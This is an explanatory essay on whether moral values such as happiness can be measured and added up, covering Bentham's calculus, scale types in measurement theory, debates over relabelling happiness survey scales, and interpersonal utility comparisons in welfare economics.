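# Can Moral Values Be Quantified and Added? Happiness, Justice and Human Life

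## What does it take to put a number on a moral value?

Quantifying moral value means trying to say how much better one outcome is than another, usually by giving numbers to each person's gains and losses and adding them up. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, have long relied on it. Welfare economists use versions of it, as do public agencies that weigh the cost of a regulation against the lives it would save. In this debate, *well-being* means how good a life, or a part of it, is for the person who lives it, and *utility* means a number that represents a person's well-being or preferences.

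The classic statement of the method comes from the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789). Bentham reasoned that legislators work by means of pleasures and pains, so they have to know the force of each. For one person, the value of a pleasure taken by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. Judging an act also requires considering the pleasure's fecundity, the chance that it will lead to more pleasures, and its purity, the chance that no pain will follow it. The last factor is extent, the number of people the act affects.

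Bentham's calculation starts with the person the act affects most directly. It assigns a value to each pleasure and pain that the act first produces for that person, and to each that comes later. Subtracting the total of the pains from the total of the pleasures gives the act's good or bad tendency for that person. The calculation is repeated for everyone else concerned, and the balances are added. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement or law. He asked people to keep the procedure in view because he thought their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to it. Earlier in the century, Hutcheson's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* had set out an algebra of virtue, in which the good an agent produces equals benevolence times ability (M = B × A) and virtue is therefore M/A. Hutcheson granted that such mathematics might at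 first seem "extravagant and wild".

Most of Bentham's circumstances have a unit. Clocks and calendars measure duration and delay, probabilities measure certainty, and counting people measures extent. Intensity, the part that concerns the feeling itself, has no such unit. In Bentham's own example of everyday calculation, people value an estate in land by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it and how soon, but never by the intensity of the pleasure it will give, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The Bentham scholar Michael Quinn, in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), cites a manuscript note in which Bentham wrote that money divides into countable parts and pleasure does not. Quinn also cites an essay on lotteries where Bentham admitted how hard it is to equate something that matters chiefly for its intensity with something that matters chiefly for its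 duration. Bentham still could not believe that a moment's regret over a blank ticket outweighs the long hope before it, so he could rank the two without having a unit for either. Economists took up the scheme anyway. In *The theory of political economy*, Jevons copied out the first four circumstances under the heading "Pleasure and Pain as Quantities".

Critics object to adding up values for different reasons. Some deny that there is any quantity to measure. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016), for example, does not believe that happiness or suffering comes in amounts with enough structure to be added. Others accept that each person has a private scale but deny that anything connects one person's scale with another's, a doubt especially common among economists. It is also hard to put different kinds of good and bad on one scale. Close friendships are plausibly good for a person and being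 deceived is plausibly bad, but Knutsson says it hardly makes sense to claim that somebody has close friendships five times as much as they are deceived. And some critics suspect that a person who calls a pleasure greater than a pain is only saying that the pleasure was worth the pain, not measuring either.

### What the numbers represent

Psychologists and physicists had a similar quarrel in the 1930s. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured. Its test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had published with a colleague. One member argued that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to its stimulus is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. The committee never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946)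 replied that the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He favoured a broad definition, in which measuring is assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and different rules produce different kinds of scale.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, gave this idea an exact form. We start with objects and an observable relation between them, such as which of two weights sinks on a balance. We then give each object a number so that the heavier of any two always gets the larger number. "Greater than" among the numbers now has the same structure as "heavier than" among the weights, so we can draw conclusions about the weights by calculating.

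We must also ask how many other assignments of numbers would have worked just as well. Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under all of those assignments. "Stendhal weighed 150" is not meaningful without a unit, but "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" is, because the ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms. Philosophers still argue about how to understand this body of theory. Rizza (2025) complains that recent accounts have cut it off from the scientific work that gave it its purpose.

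A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers are allowed. On an *ordinal scale*, any change that preserves the order is allowed. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and gives gypsum 2, topaz 8 and diamond 10. Although 2 + 8 = 10, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that we can't conclude that gypsum's hardness and topaz's hardness add up to diamond's. Squaring the numbers gives 4, 64 and 100, which preserves the order, but 4 + 64 is not 100.

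An *interval scale* is stricter. It only allows one to multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant to the result (x′ = kx + c), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees and 9 degrees). But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Comparisons of sums can also change. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of readings of 1, 2 and 2. The first two add up to more than the third, but subtracting 1 from every reading makes their sum equal to it (0 + 1 = 1). Comparisons of averages are more stable. If January was warmer on average than February in Celsius, it was also warmer in Fahrenheit.

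Values on a *ratio scale* can be converted to another unit only by multiplying them by a positive constant (x′ = kx), because the zero point is fixed. Zero grams and zero ounces both mean no mass. If one object is twice as heavy as another, or two objects together outweigh a third, that is therefore true in every unit.

The type of scale depends partly on the method of measurement. The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other methods that put hardness on a ratio scale. Temperature, too, has a true zero on the absolute scale. So a critic who shows that some questionnaire only ranks people's happiness has not shown that happiness can only be ranked. The fact that nobody can pile one pleasure on top of another does not settle the matter either. Stevens pointed out that, with three suitably built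 balances, one could make a full set of standard weights without ever putting two of them in the same pan. These examples only leave open the possibility that happiness fits an interval or ratio scale. Someone who claims that it does has to say which relations among experiences or lives are represented by the structure such a scale adds to a ranking.

### Two totals that depend on the scale

Suppose a policy raises Ann's well-being by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2, so the total rises by 1. Suppose also that Ann and Bob each have their own interval scale, with nothing to relate one scale to the other. Doubling all of Bob's numbers then gives an equally good scale for him, just as a table can be measured in half-inches instead of inches. Bob now loses 4 and the total falls by 1, although the policy affects his life exactly as before. In general, we can multiply Ann's numbers by any positive *a* and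 Bob's by any positive *b*. The total then changes by 3*a* − 2*b*, which is a gain when *b* is less than 1.5*a* and a loss when it is more. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, compares this to judging which of two rooms is warmer without knowing whether their thermometers use the same degrees. Bentham himself saw a difficulty like this, and called the addition of different people's happiness a fiction.

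Moving Bob's zero doesn't change his gains or losses. If we add 50 to all his numbers, his "before" and "after" both rise by 50, so he still loses 2. As long as the same people exist in both outcomes, a shared unit is enough to settle whether gains exceed losses. But Nebel warns that a sum of people's gains and losses is not yet a sum of their well-being. Similarly, if two objects each have a temperature of 2 °C, adding the readings gives 4, which is the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water but not the sum of their temperatures.

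Doubling Bob's numbers could also express the moral opinion that his losses deserve twice the weight of Ann's. The two doublings look identical on paper. The slogan that John Stuart Mill attributed to Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", forbids the moral kind. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* quotes Mill as saying that the greatest-happiness principle is "a mere form of words" unless equal amounts of happiness count equally, whoever enjoys them. But Ann's and Bob's separate scales do not define equal amounts, so the slogan cannot be applied until somebody fixes a common unit.

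A different problem appears when the number of people varies. Compare three people at level 10 with four people at level 8, this time with everyone on the same interval scale, including the same unit. The totals are 30 and 32, so the larger group has the higher total. Now subtract 5 from every level, which an interval scale permits. The totals become 15 and 12, and the smaller group has the higher total. The larger group leads only if we subtract less than 2, and at exactly 2 the groups tie. The smaller group always has the higher average, because the subtraction lowers both averages equally. The ranking by totals can change because the larger group has an extra person, whose contribution depends on how far that person's level is above or below zero. Nebel argues that picking a level and calling it zero does not solve the problem, just as calling the freezing point of water zero does not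 mean that ice has no temperature.

The two examples yield a list of what the arithmetic needs, in which each line presupposes the ones above it.

| Claim | What the numbers need | What would upset the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is better off in one outcome than in another | An order | Reordering Ann's levels |
| One change helps Ann more than another change does | Comparable differences | Stretching her scale unevenly, for instance by squaring |
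| Ann gains more than Bob loses | A unit shared between people | Rescaling Bob alone |
| One group has a higher average than a group of another size | Levels comparable between people | Moving one person's zero alone |
| One group has a higher total than a group of another size | A real zero | Moving everyone's zero together |

How much of the list a person needs depends on the claim they want to make. A government comparing two tax plans for the same citizens needs a shared unit to total the gains and losses, but not a real zero. Knutsson's subject, the claim that a population contains more happiness than suffering, takes the whole list. One has to be able to say something like "Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of Ben, of Chloe and of Diana", and then compute −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Nebel would also ask for a way of combining lives that addition can represent, as it represents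 laying rods end to end. Measurement theorists state the conditions for this as formal axioms.

### Existence, knowledge and action

People who argue about moral arithmetic tend to mix up three questions: whether a value has a magnitude, whether anyone can find out what that magnitude is, and whether people ought to act on the total.

A quantity can exist even if nobody can know it. Some definite number of people died of plague in 1349, but no historian will ever know it exactly. Knutsson makes the same distinction for suffering: a population might contain a specific amount of it even if that information isn't available to anyone. Many of Bentham's difficulties also concerned knowledge. On Quinn's reading, Bentham understood that a legislator has only indirect access to pleasure and pain, that both usually depend on socially shaped beliefs, and that every inference about them can go wrong.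 He still thought calculation was the only route to a rational morality. The objection that nobody can see into another person's mind is also about knowledge, and by itself it is a reason to seek better evidence and allow wider margins of error. Showing that the quantity doesn't exist takes a further argument. If no conceivable evidence could bear on how Ann's unit compares with Bob's, a critic can fairly ask what fact about the comparison is supposed to be unknown.

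Whether to act on a total is a moral question that even perfect measurement would not settle. Derek Parfit, a philosopher known for his work on the ethics of population, wrote that very many lives might together contain a greater sum of well-being, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each might contain a greater mass of milk. As Nebel notes, Parfit thought this sum existed but denied that it is all that matters. Similarly, somebody who refuses to let one person suffer agony to spare a million people a mild headache may accept every figure and still object to *aggregation*, the combining of different people's gains and losses into one overall assessment. In his list of questions no utilitarian can evade, Binmore likewise separates what utility is from why anyone should add it up across people and why a person should maximize the sum instead of their own share. An egoist could measure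 everybody's pleasure perfectly and still see no reason to consider anyone's but their own.

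## Can happiness be measured?

In 1871 an anonymous reviewer of Jevons's book complained that doing mathematics with pleasures requires first expressing them as ratios, for example by saying that the pleasure of a beefsteak is to the pleasure of a beer as five is to four. The reviewer thought such a statement had no particular meaning. Skyrms and Narens (2019) quote the complaint in *Measuring the hedonimeter* and try to answer it.

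Researchers put numbers on happiness in two main ways. Some add up the pleasures and pains of successive moments. Others ask people how happy they are, or how satisfied with their lives, on a scale such as 0 to 10. In this section, *utility* means pleasure and pain as people feel them, which economists call experienced utility to distinguish it from the utility they infer from choices.

### Edgeworth's unit

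In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. If the reviewer can notice five such steps between feeling nothing in particular and enjoying the beefsteak, and four between feeling nothing and enjoying the beer, the ratio of the two pleasures is five to four. Edgeworth took it as an unprovable first principle that these steps are equal for everyone.

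Counting the steps is difficult because two pleasures that seem the same may not be equal. Someone who likes two spoonfuls of sugar in coffee may taste no difference between 2 spoonfuls and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, and still prefer 2 to 1.9. It is also unclear whether a step near the bottom of the scale is as big as one near the top. With weights, we can check this by measuring mass. A person who can just tell 100 grams from 102 may need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram, so two equally noticeable steps can differ tenfold in mass. We have no independent measure of pleasure to check against, which is why Edgeworth needed an axiom.

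The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used the unit for a different purpose in 1975. He assumed that society is better off overall if at least half the people notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. He reasoned that if half the people instead gain a step only just too small to notice, and the other half lose one, society is exactly as well off as before. Suppose two such changes affect four people. The first raises Ann and Bob by one step and lowers Carol and Dan by one. The second raises Ann and Carol and lowers Bob and Dan. Bob and Carol are back where they started, Ann is two steps up and Dan is two steps down, and by Ng's rule society is no better or worse off. The same argument works for any pair of people, so everybody's steps count equally, and social welfare is the unweighted sum of individual utilities.

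The equality of noticeable steps in Ng's argument comes from the rule about majorities, which is a moral premise. Suppose one person can distinguish a hundred levels between misery and bliss, and another only fifty. On Ng's view, moving the first person from misery to bliss does twice as much good as moving the second. Someone who doubts that every noticeable step feels equally large has no reason to accept that.

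### Adding up moments

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin took another route in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Suppose we have a record of how good or bad a person felt at every moment of an episode, with a neutral point in between. The record only has to rank the moments. Three rules then say how to rank whole episodes. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value. Making a moment better never makes the episode worse. And if we replace one part of an episode with something better, the whole gets better too. Anyone who follows these rules will rank episodes as if by the formula

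total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *u*(*t*) is the recorded feeling at time *t*, and *v* turns each recorded feeling into a value, with zero for the neutral point. If the feeling stays constant, the total is just its value multiplied by how long it lasts.

Duration lets us compare pleasures as a balance lets us compare weights. If a diner finds four minutes of the beefsteak exactly as good as five minutes of the beer, then the beefsteak's value per minute is 5/4 that of the beer, which gives the reviewer's "five to four" a meaning, at least for that diner.

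Skyrms and Narens explain why this produces a ratio scale. They begin with episodes that all last an hour. Spending two thirds of the hour at intensity A and one third at intensity B is like holding a lottery ticket with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to construct utilities from a person's preferences between gambles, and the same mathematics works for shares of an hour. But it only gives an interval scale. Skyrms and Narens get a real zero by letting episodes vary in length and joining them end to end, like rods. An episode that lasts no time must have a value of zero, so a feeling has zero intensity if a stretch of it is worth as much as no episode. One episode can then be twice as good as another for the same person. But the unit is still arbitrary, so the method does not connect Ann's scale with Bob's.

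On this account, the order of the moments makes no difference. That seems wrong to anyone who prefers dessert after the main course. Skyrms and Narens reply on Bentham's behalf that rearranging the courses changes how much pleasure each one gives, not just when it comes. They also concede that some of the mathematical conditions are psychologically questionable. For example, a person must be able to compare any two episodes, and a mild ache that lasts long enough must add up to any agony, however severe.

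Someone also has to judge that four minutes of one feeling are as good as five minutes of another. If, as Knutsson thinks, comparisons of happiness with suffering are partly value judgements, the formula organises those judgements consistently but still depends on them.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman and others had found that people's judgements of past episodes break these rules. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier had 32 volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other had the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more, while the water warmed to a still unpleasant 15 °C. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

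Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found something similar when they asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length was almost unrelated to how bad patients later said the procedure had been. Pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes mattered far more. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctors added a short period at the end in which the instrument stayed in place, causing only mild discomfort. Despite the extra discomfort, these patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness on average, against 4.9 for the others.

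The longer cold-water trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, so by the formula it was worse. If the formula is right, most of the volunteers chose wrongly because they remembered the trials badly. But a critic can answer that a painful episode really is less bad as a whole if it tapers off, which means that the order of the moments matters. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because they compare people's memories with the total without testing whether the total correctly measures how bad an episode is.

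These findings do count against using memory to work out the total. They also make measurement harder, because if people ignore duration when they look back, we can hardly rely on their recollections to establish that four minutes of one feeling equal five of another. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin offered their rules as norms for someone who can see the complete record, and that person's judgements would have to set the scale.

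### Relabelling the answers

Most research on happiness uses a single survey question instead. The US General Social Survey, for example, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers usually number such answers 1, 2 and 3 and compare the averages of different groups. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) objected that the answers can only be ranked, and that the averages depend on the numbers researchers choose.

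Suppose everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answer 1 and the other half answer 3. Both groups average 2. But we could just as well label the answers 1, 2 and 4, since that keeps them in order. Group A then still averages 2, but group B averages 2.5. With the labels 1, 2.5 and 3, group A averages 2.5 and group B averages 2, even though nobody's answer has changed. Choosing the labels amounts to giving an opinion about whether the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is bigger or smaller than the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

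Some comparisons are immune to relabelling. If, at every point on the scale, group B has at least as large a share of people at that point or above, then no set of increasing labels can put group A ahead. But Bond and Lang think that even this is not enough, because people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. In a draft of the same paper, Bond and Lang (2016) give this example:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
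|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier under any labels. Standard statistical models assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve, and that people move up a category when their happiness passes 0 and again when it passes 1. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59 for A, and a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68 for B. B's happiness is higher on average but also more spread out, so roughly the bottom 13% of B are worse off than their counterparts in A.

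A change of scale that stretches the lower end can make those people decisive. One such change replaces every level of happiness *x* with −e^(−*cx*), where *c* is a positive number, and keeps everybody in the same order. A group with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* then has an average of −e^(−*cm* + *c*²*s*²/2), so a wider spread lowers the average. With *c* = 2, A's average is about −0.74 and B's about −0.76, so A now has the higher average. Bond and Lang prove that some change of scale will reverse the ranking whenever the two spreads differ, and in practice they always do.

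The argument would still apply if everyone reported their happiness honestly and used the scale in the same way, as long as happiness itself can only be ranked. In a companion paper with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) could reverse all nine of the well-known findings they re-examined, including those on the effects of marriage, children and disability, and on the declining happiness of American women.

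One of these was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not become happier on average as the country grew richer. Between 1973 and 2006, average happiness fell slightly while national income per head rose, but the spread of happiness also fell, so stretching the lower end of the scale far enough turns the decline into a rise.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, used the same data but varied only the numerical labels for the three answers. As income rose, fewer people said they were "very happy", but fewer also said "not too happy". The overall trend depends on how these changes are weighted. It turns positive when the gap between the bottom and middle labels is more than 2.11 times the gap between the middle and top ones, but no choice of labels makes the rise statistically significant.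 Kaiser and Vendrik consider Bond and Lang's stronger reversals speculative because those reversals rely on assumptions about how happiness varies among people who gave the same answer.

### How people space the scale

Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone are not enough to show how far apart they are. Their critics have therefore looked for other evidence. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. They tested how well people's satisfaction in one year predicted whether they would move house, leave a partner, change jobs or go into hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about people's income, education, family and work. The widest margin was for job changes in Britain,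 where the satisfaction score explained 4.4% of the variation and the other facts 2.0%. Most margins were much smaller.

This makes it hard to argue that the numbers are meaningless, but prediction alone shows only that their order means something. Bond and Lang point out that school test scores predict wages, yet few people think that equal differences in test scores are equal differences in knowledge. Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving falls in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rises, flattening somewhat towards the top. That would support equal spacing if each additional unit of misery made people more likely to leave by the same amount, but we do not know that it does.

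In April 2026, for the June 2026 revision of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK an ordinary life-satisfaction question, with answers from 0 to 10. The participants then positioned the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise the result in a number *C*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. *C* is 0 if the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the entire scale. In the example above, the labels 1, 2 and 4 have a *C* of 0.33, and the labels 1, 2.5 and 3 have a *C* of 0.5.

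The average in their preferred estimate was 0.17. About 36% of the participants said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and hardly anyone had a *C* above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that most people depart only mildly from equal spacing, and they treat values up to about 0.20 as plausible. These values are toward the equal-spacing end of the scale, but they are not far below the average of about 0.3 that comes from placing the numbers at random.

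They also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the participants' actual height, which gave a *C* of 0.14. So people space their answers fairly evenly when they rate something that has a unit. Applying this result to happiness assumes that people do the same there, and that levels of happiness differ by definite amounts. A critic who thinks levels of happiness can only be ranked will say that the participants were just spacing their answers neatly.

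### Which findings survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contained 28,522 estimates. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change direction, so that something that seemed to make people happier seems to make them less happy. If *C* has to stay within the plausible range, about 25% can change direction, and most of these were already weak results. Among the main findings that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, almost none changed direction under a plausible relabelling.

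Statistical significance is more fragile. About 85% of the findings that had only just passed the 5% test (with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05) could fail it under a plausible relabelling, while about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 still passed under any relabelling. The problem also affects research on other subjects. In the leading economics journals, results about trust and attitudes to risk were easier to reverse than results about well-being.

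The sizes of effects are much less robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this with Gallup survey data from over 1.2 million Americans between 2008 and 2017. The table shows how several characteristics were related to how people rated their lives, holding the others constant. Effect sizes are given relative to the effect of multiplying income by about 2.7.

| Characteristic | Can any relabelling reverse the direction? | Size with equal gaps | Size with *C* up to 0.20 |
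|---|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | No | −1.65 | −1.91 to −1.49 |
| Having a partner | No | 1.03 | 0.70 to 1.46 |
| Being female | No | 0.71 | 0.44 to 1.14 |
| High education | Yes, from *C* = 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.45 to 1.04 |
| Larger household | Yes, from *C* = 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 to −0.05 |

Unemployed people rated their lives lower under every relabelling, though relabelling does change the estimate of how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. At the median income of $54,000, the estimate is about $226,000 a year if the gaps between answers are equal, and anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 under plausible relabellings. In nine published studies of unemployment and income, the average ratio between the two effects ranged from about −2 to −5. Anyone who uses such surveys to put a price on things needs these ratios, which depend on the spacing more than the rest of the evidence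 does.

The Easterlin paradox is a harder case. The relabelling that cancels the American decline has a *C* of about 0.36, well outside the plausible range. But that range comes from a scale with eleven possible answers, and Kaiser and Vendrik report that people seem to space three-point scales less evenly. Even under the ordinary labels, the decline was not statistically significant. The American data therefore give little support to the claim that happiness rose with income or that it fell.

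### When people use the scale differently

So far we have assumed that everyone uses the same scale, even if its gaps are uneven. To test this, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online workers to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as how dark a circle is, from 0 to 100. People who gave these items higher numbers also tended to give higher numbers to their own well-being, and people who used more of the scale for these items tended to use more of it for well-being.

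Benjamin and colleagues describe how each person uses the response scale with two numbers. A "shifter" moves all of their answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose Bob's answer is always 30 plus half of what a typical person would say. When a typical person's answer rises from 40 to 80, Bob's rises from 50 to 70. Researchers who follow the same people over time often compare each person only with themselves. This removes a constant shifter but not the stretcher, so Bob's improvement still looks half as big as it should.

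These habits affect some results more than others. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for them, the relation between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income barely changed, but several results about anxiety did. Estimates of inequality changed most. The variance in well-being between people fell by more than half after they removed both random error and differences in scale use. The method misses some differences, because somebody may rate circles like everyone else and still have unusual standards for a satisfying life. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are the kind of general habit they correct for.

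Some people also use only a few numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much extra income raises life satisfaction, and education has seemed to do little good or even some harm. Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that personal characteristics explained very little of the variation in how people spaced the scale. Their finding is compatible with the results of Benjamin and colleagues, because Kaiser and Lepinteur fixed the ends of the line for everyone, so their test could not detect differences in how much happiness a 10 stands for.

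### One person over time, and groups

If Ann answers 5 one year and 7 the next, she is probably happier, provided she has not changed how she uses the scale. This comparison requires only that higher numbers mean more happiness. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that over about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretchers (how widely they spread their answers) persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shifters (how high or low they place their answers overall) did. A small rise in Ann's answers could therefore be a change in her standards. Similarly, people who report their old level of happiness some years after a misfortune may have recovered, or they may have come to expect less.

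To say that Ann's rise from 5 to 7 was twice as large as a later rise from 7 to 8, we must also assume that each step on the scale represents the same change in happiness. This seems roughly true for many people. But we can't infer from the survey that she is twice as happy at 8 as at 4, because the bottom of the scale is the worst available answer, not necessarily the point at which life feels neither good nor bad. A record of how good or bad each moment felt could supply a real zero, if we trusted the judgements that went into it.

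Averaging over large groups helps with some of this. If people who tend to give high or low scores are equally common in both groups, their habits cancel out, and assigning people to groups at random makes that likely at the start of an experiment. If people also space their answers roughly as Kaiser and Lepinteur found, a large and precisely estimated difference between the two averages is good evidence of which group is happier, but much weaker evidence of how much happier it is.

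Researchers who want to avoid the assumption about spacing can compare medians, since relabelling never changes which answer the middle person gave. But the median stays the same however miserable the people at the bottom become, so a utilitarian cannot use it to tell whether total happiness has gone up or down.

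## Can different people's happiness be compared, and what can economists say if it cannot?

Researchers who compare the average happiness of two groups assume that a rating of 7 represents about as much happiness in one group as in the other. Many economists have doubted that anyone could have evidence for this. They question *interpersonal comparisons*, which are judgements that one person is better off than another, or gains more than another loses. In this section, *utility* again represents well-being, except in *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, which represents a person's preferences between gambles.

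### Inscrutable minds and value judgements

Jevons thought it was hard even to conceive of a unit of pleasure or pain. He proposed measuring feelings by their effects, as physicists measure gravity by the motion of a pendulum. If a worker cannot decide whether to stay another hour, this shows that the pain of that hour roughly equals the pleasure of what the wages would buy.

But the worker weighs both of these in one mind. Ann weighs her own tiredness against her own wages, so her choices don't reveal how her feelings compare with Bob's. Jevons imagined that one person might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If all that person's pleasures and pains were larger in the same proportion, they would still make the same choices, and nobody could discover the difference. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he concluded. This did not undermine his theory of prices,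 which only requires each trader to weigh their own motives.

Jevons's argument is only about what we can know, since he assumes in his story that a difference exists. He also treats choices as the only evidence. If sensitivity depends on the nervous system, a physiologist might detect a difference that does not affect the price of tea.

In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics asked what kind of claim we make when we compare two people's happiness. The question mattered for taxation. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the previous generation, had held that a pound brings far more satisfaction to an ordinary poor man than to an ordinary rich one. According to *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989), this view became the theoretical basis for taxing the rich at higher rates. Robbins objected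 in 1932 that introspection does not let one person measure what is going on in another's mind (quoted in List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, 2002). In 1938 he wrote that his own comparisons were "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact", a passage quoted at the start of Hammond's *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1991).

On this view, an economist who recommends moving a pound from rich to poor assumes that both have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and the reasons for accepting that assumption are ethical. A different assumption can lead to a different policy. Edgeworth agreed that each extra pound adds less to a person's happiness than the one before. But he thought some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others, so he could not conclude that equal incomes would produce the most happiness.

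Robbins thought it fitting for economists to keep making such assumptions and work out what follows. In the same 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". But his classification is open to challenge. Ann cannot establish by introspection that Bob is in pain at all, yet her belief that he is in pain is a belief about a fact. Robbins has to explain why "Bob is in more pain than I am" belongs in another category. His best available explanation is Jevons's, that Bob's scream is evidence of pain but Ann has no way to tell how much pain it indicates.

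### A private unit

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get more information out of choices. Suppose Ann would rather go to a concert than to dinner, and would rather go to dinner than stay at home. We give the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. Then we offer her either dinner for certain or a lottery ticket that wins the concert with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. If she finds these equally good when *p* is 0.7, dinner has a utility of 0.7. As long as her preferences between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency, the utility of every gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

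*u*(*x* with probability *p*, otherwise *y*) = *p* × *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*y*).

This gives Ann an interval scale. Her step from home to dinner (0.7) is more than twice her step from dinner to the concert (0.3). Some critics doubt that these numbers measure how much better one evening is than another, because a cautious person would want a high chance of the concert before risking dinner. But even if the numbers do measure this, we can't use them to compare Ann's evenings with Bob's, because we chose the 0 and the 1. If we multiply all her utilities by a thousand, dinner is worth 700, and so is a 0.7 chance of 1,000. Ann makes the same choices, so they still can't reveal Jevons's thousandfold difference.

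One way to compare people's utilities is to give everyone's best option a utility of 1 and everyone's worst option a utility of 0. This rule makes the distance from worst to best the same for everyone, which we had reason to doubt. Bob may hardly care how he spends the evening, for example, while Ann dreads being alone at home. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts the rule if utility means only how far a person's preferences are satisfied, but denies that this is the kind of utility that matters morally to a utilitarian.

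### Unanimity, and compensation that nobody pays

Some economists tried to do without such comparisons. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who called satisfaction "ophelimity", had already declared that "a sum of ophelimity enjoyed by different individuals does not exist" (quoted in Drakopoulos). By the *Pareto criterion*, one outcome is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Applying it requires only each person's own ranking of the outcomes.

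Few people reject the criterion, but it ranks few options. Suppose that each of ten people is equally likely to prefer either of two policies, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512, and with twenty people it is about 1 in 524,000. Real interests are not independent, but almost any tax, tariff or road makes somebody worse off. Or suppose several people are dividing a cake and each wants as much as possible. Any division that uses up the whole cake is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody can get more without someone else getting less. That includes giving the whole cake to one person, and the criterion does not rank any of these divisions above another. When Pareto himself discussed how a collectivist state should distribute goods, he assumed that somebody had solved the problem of comparison.

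In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks offered a way to rank more outcomes. *Values in Economic Science* dates the birth of the "New Welfare Economics" to that year. Under their compensation test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. The test seems to separate the size of the economic gain from who gets it.

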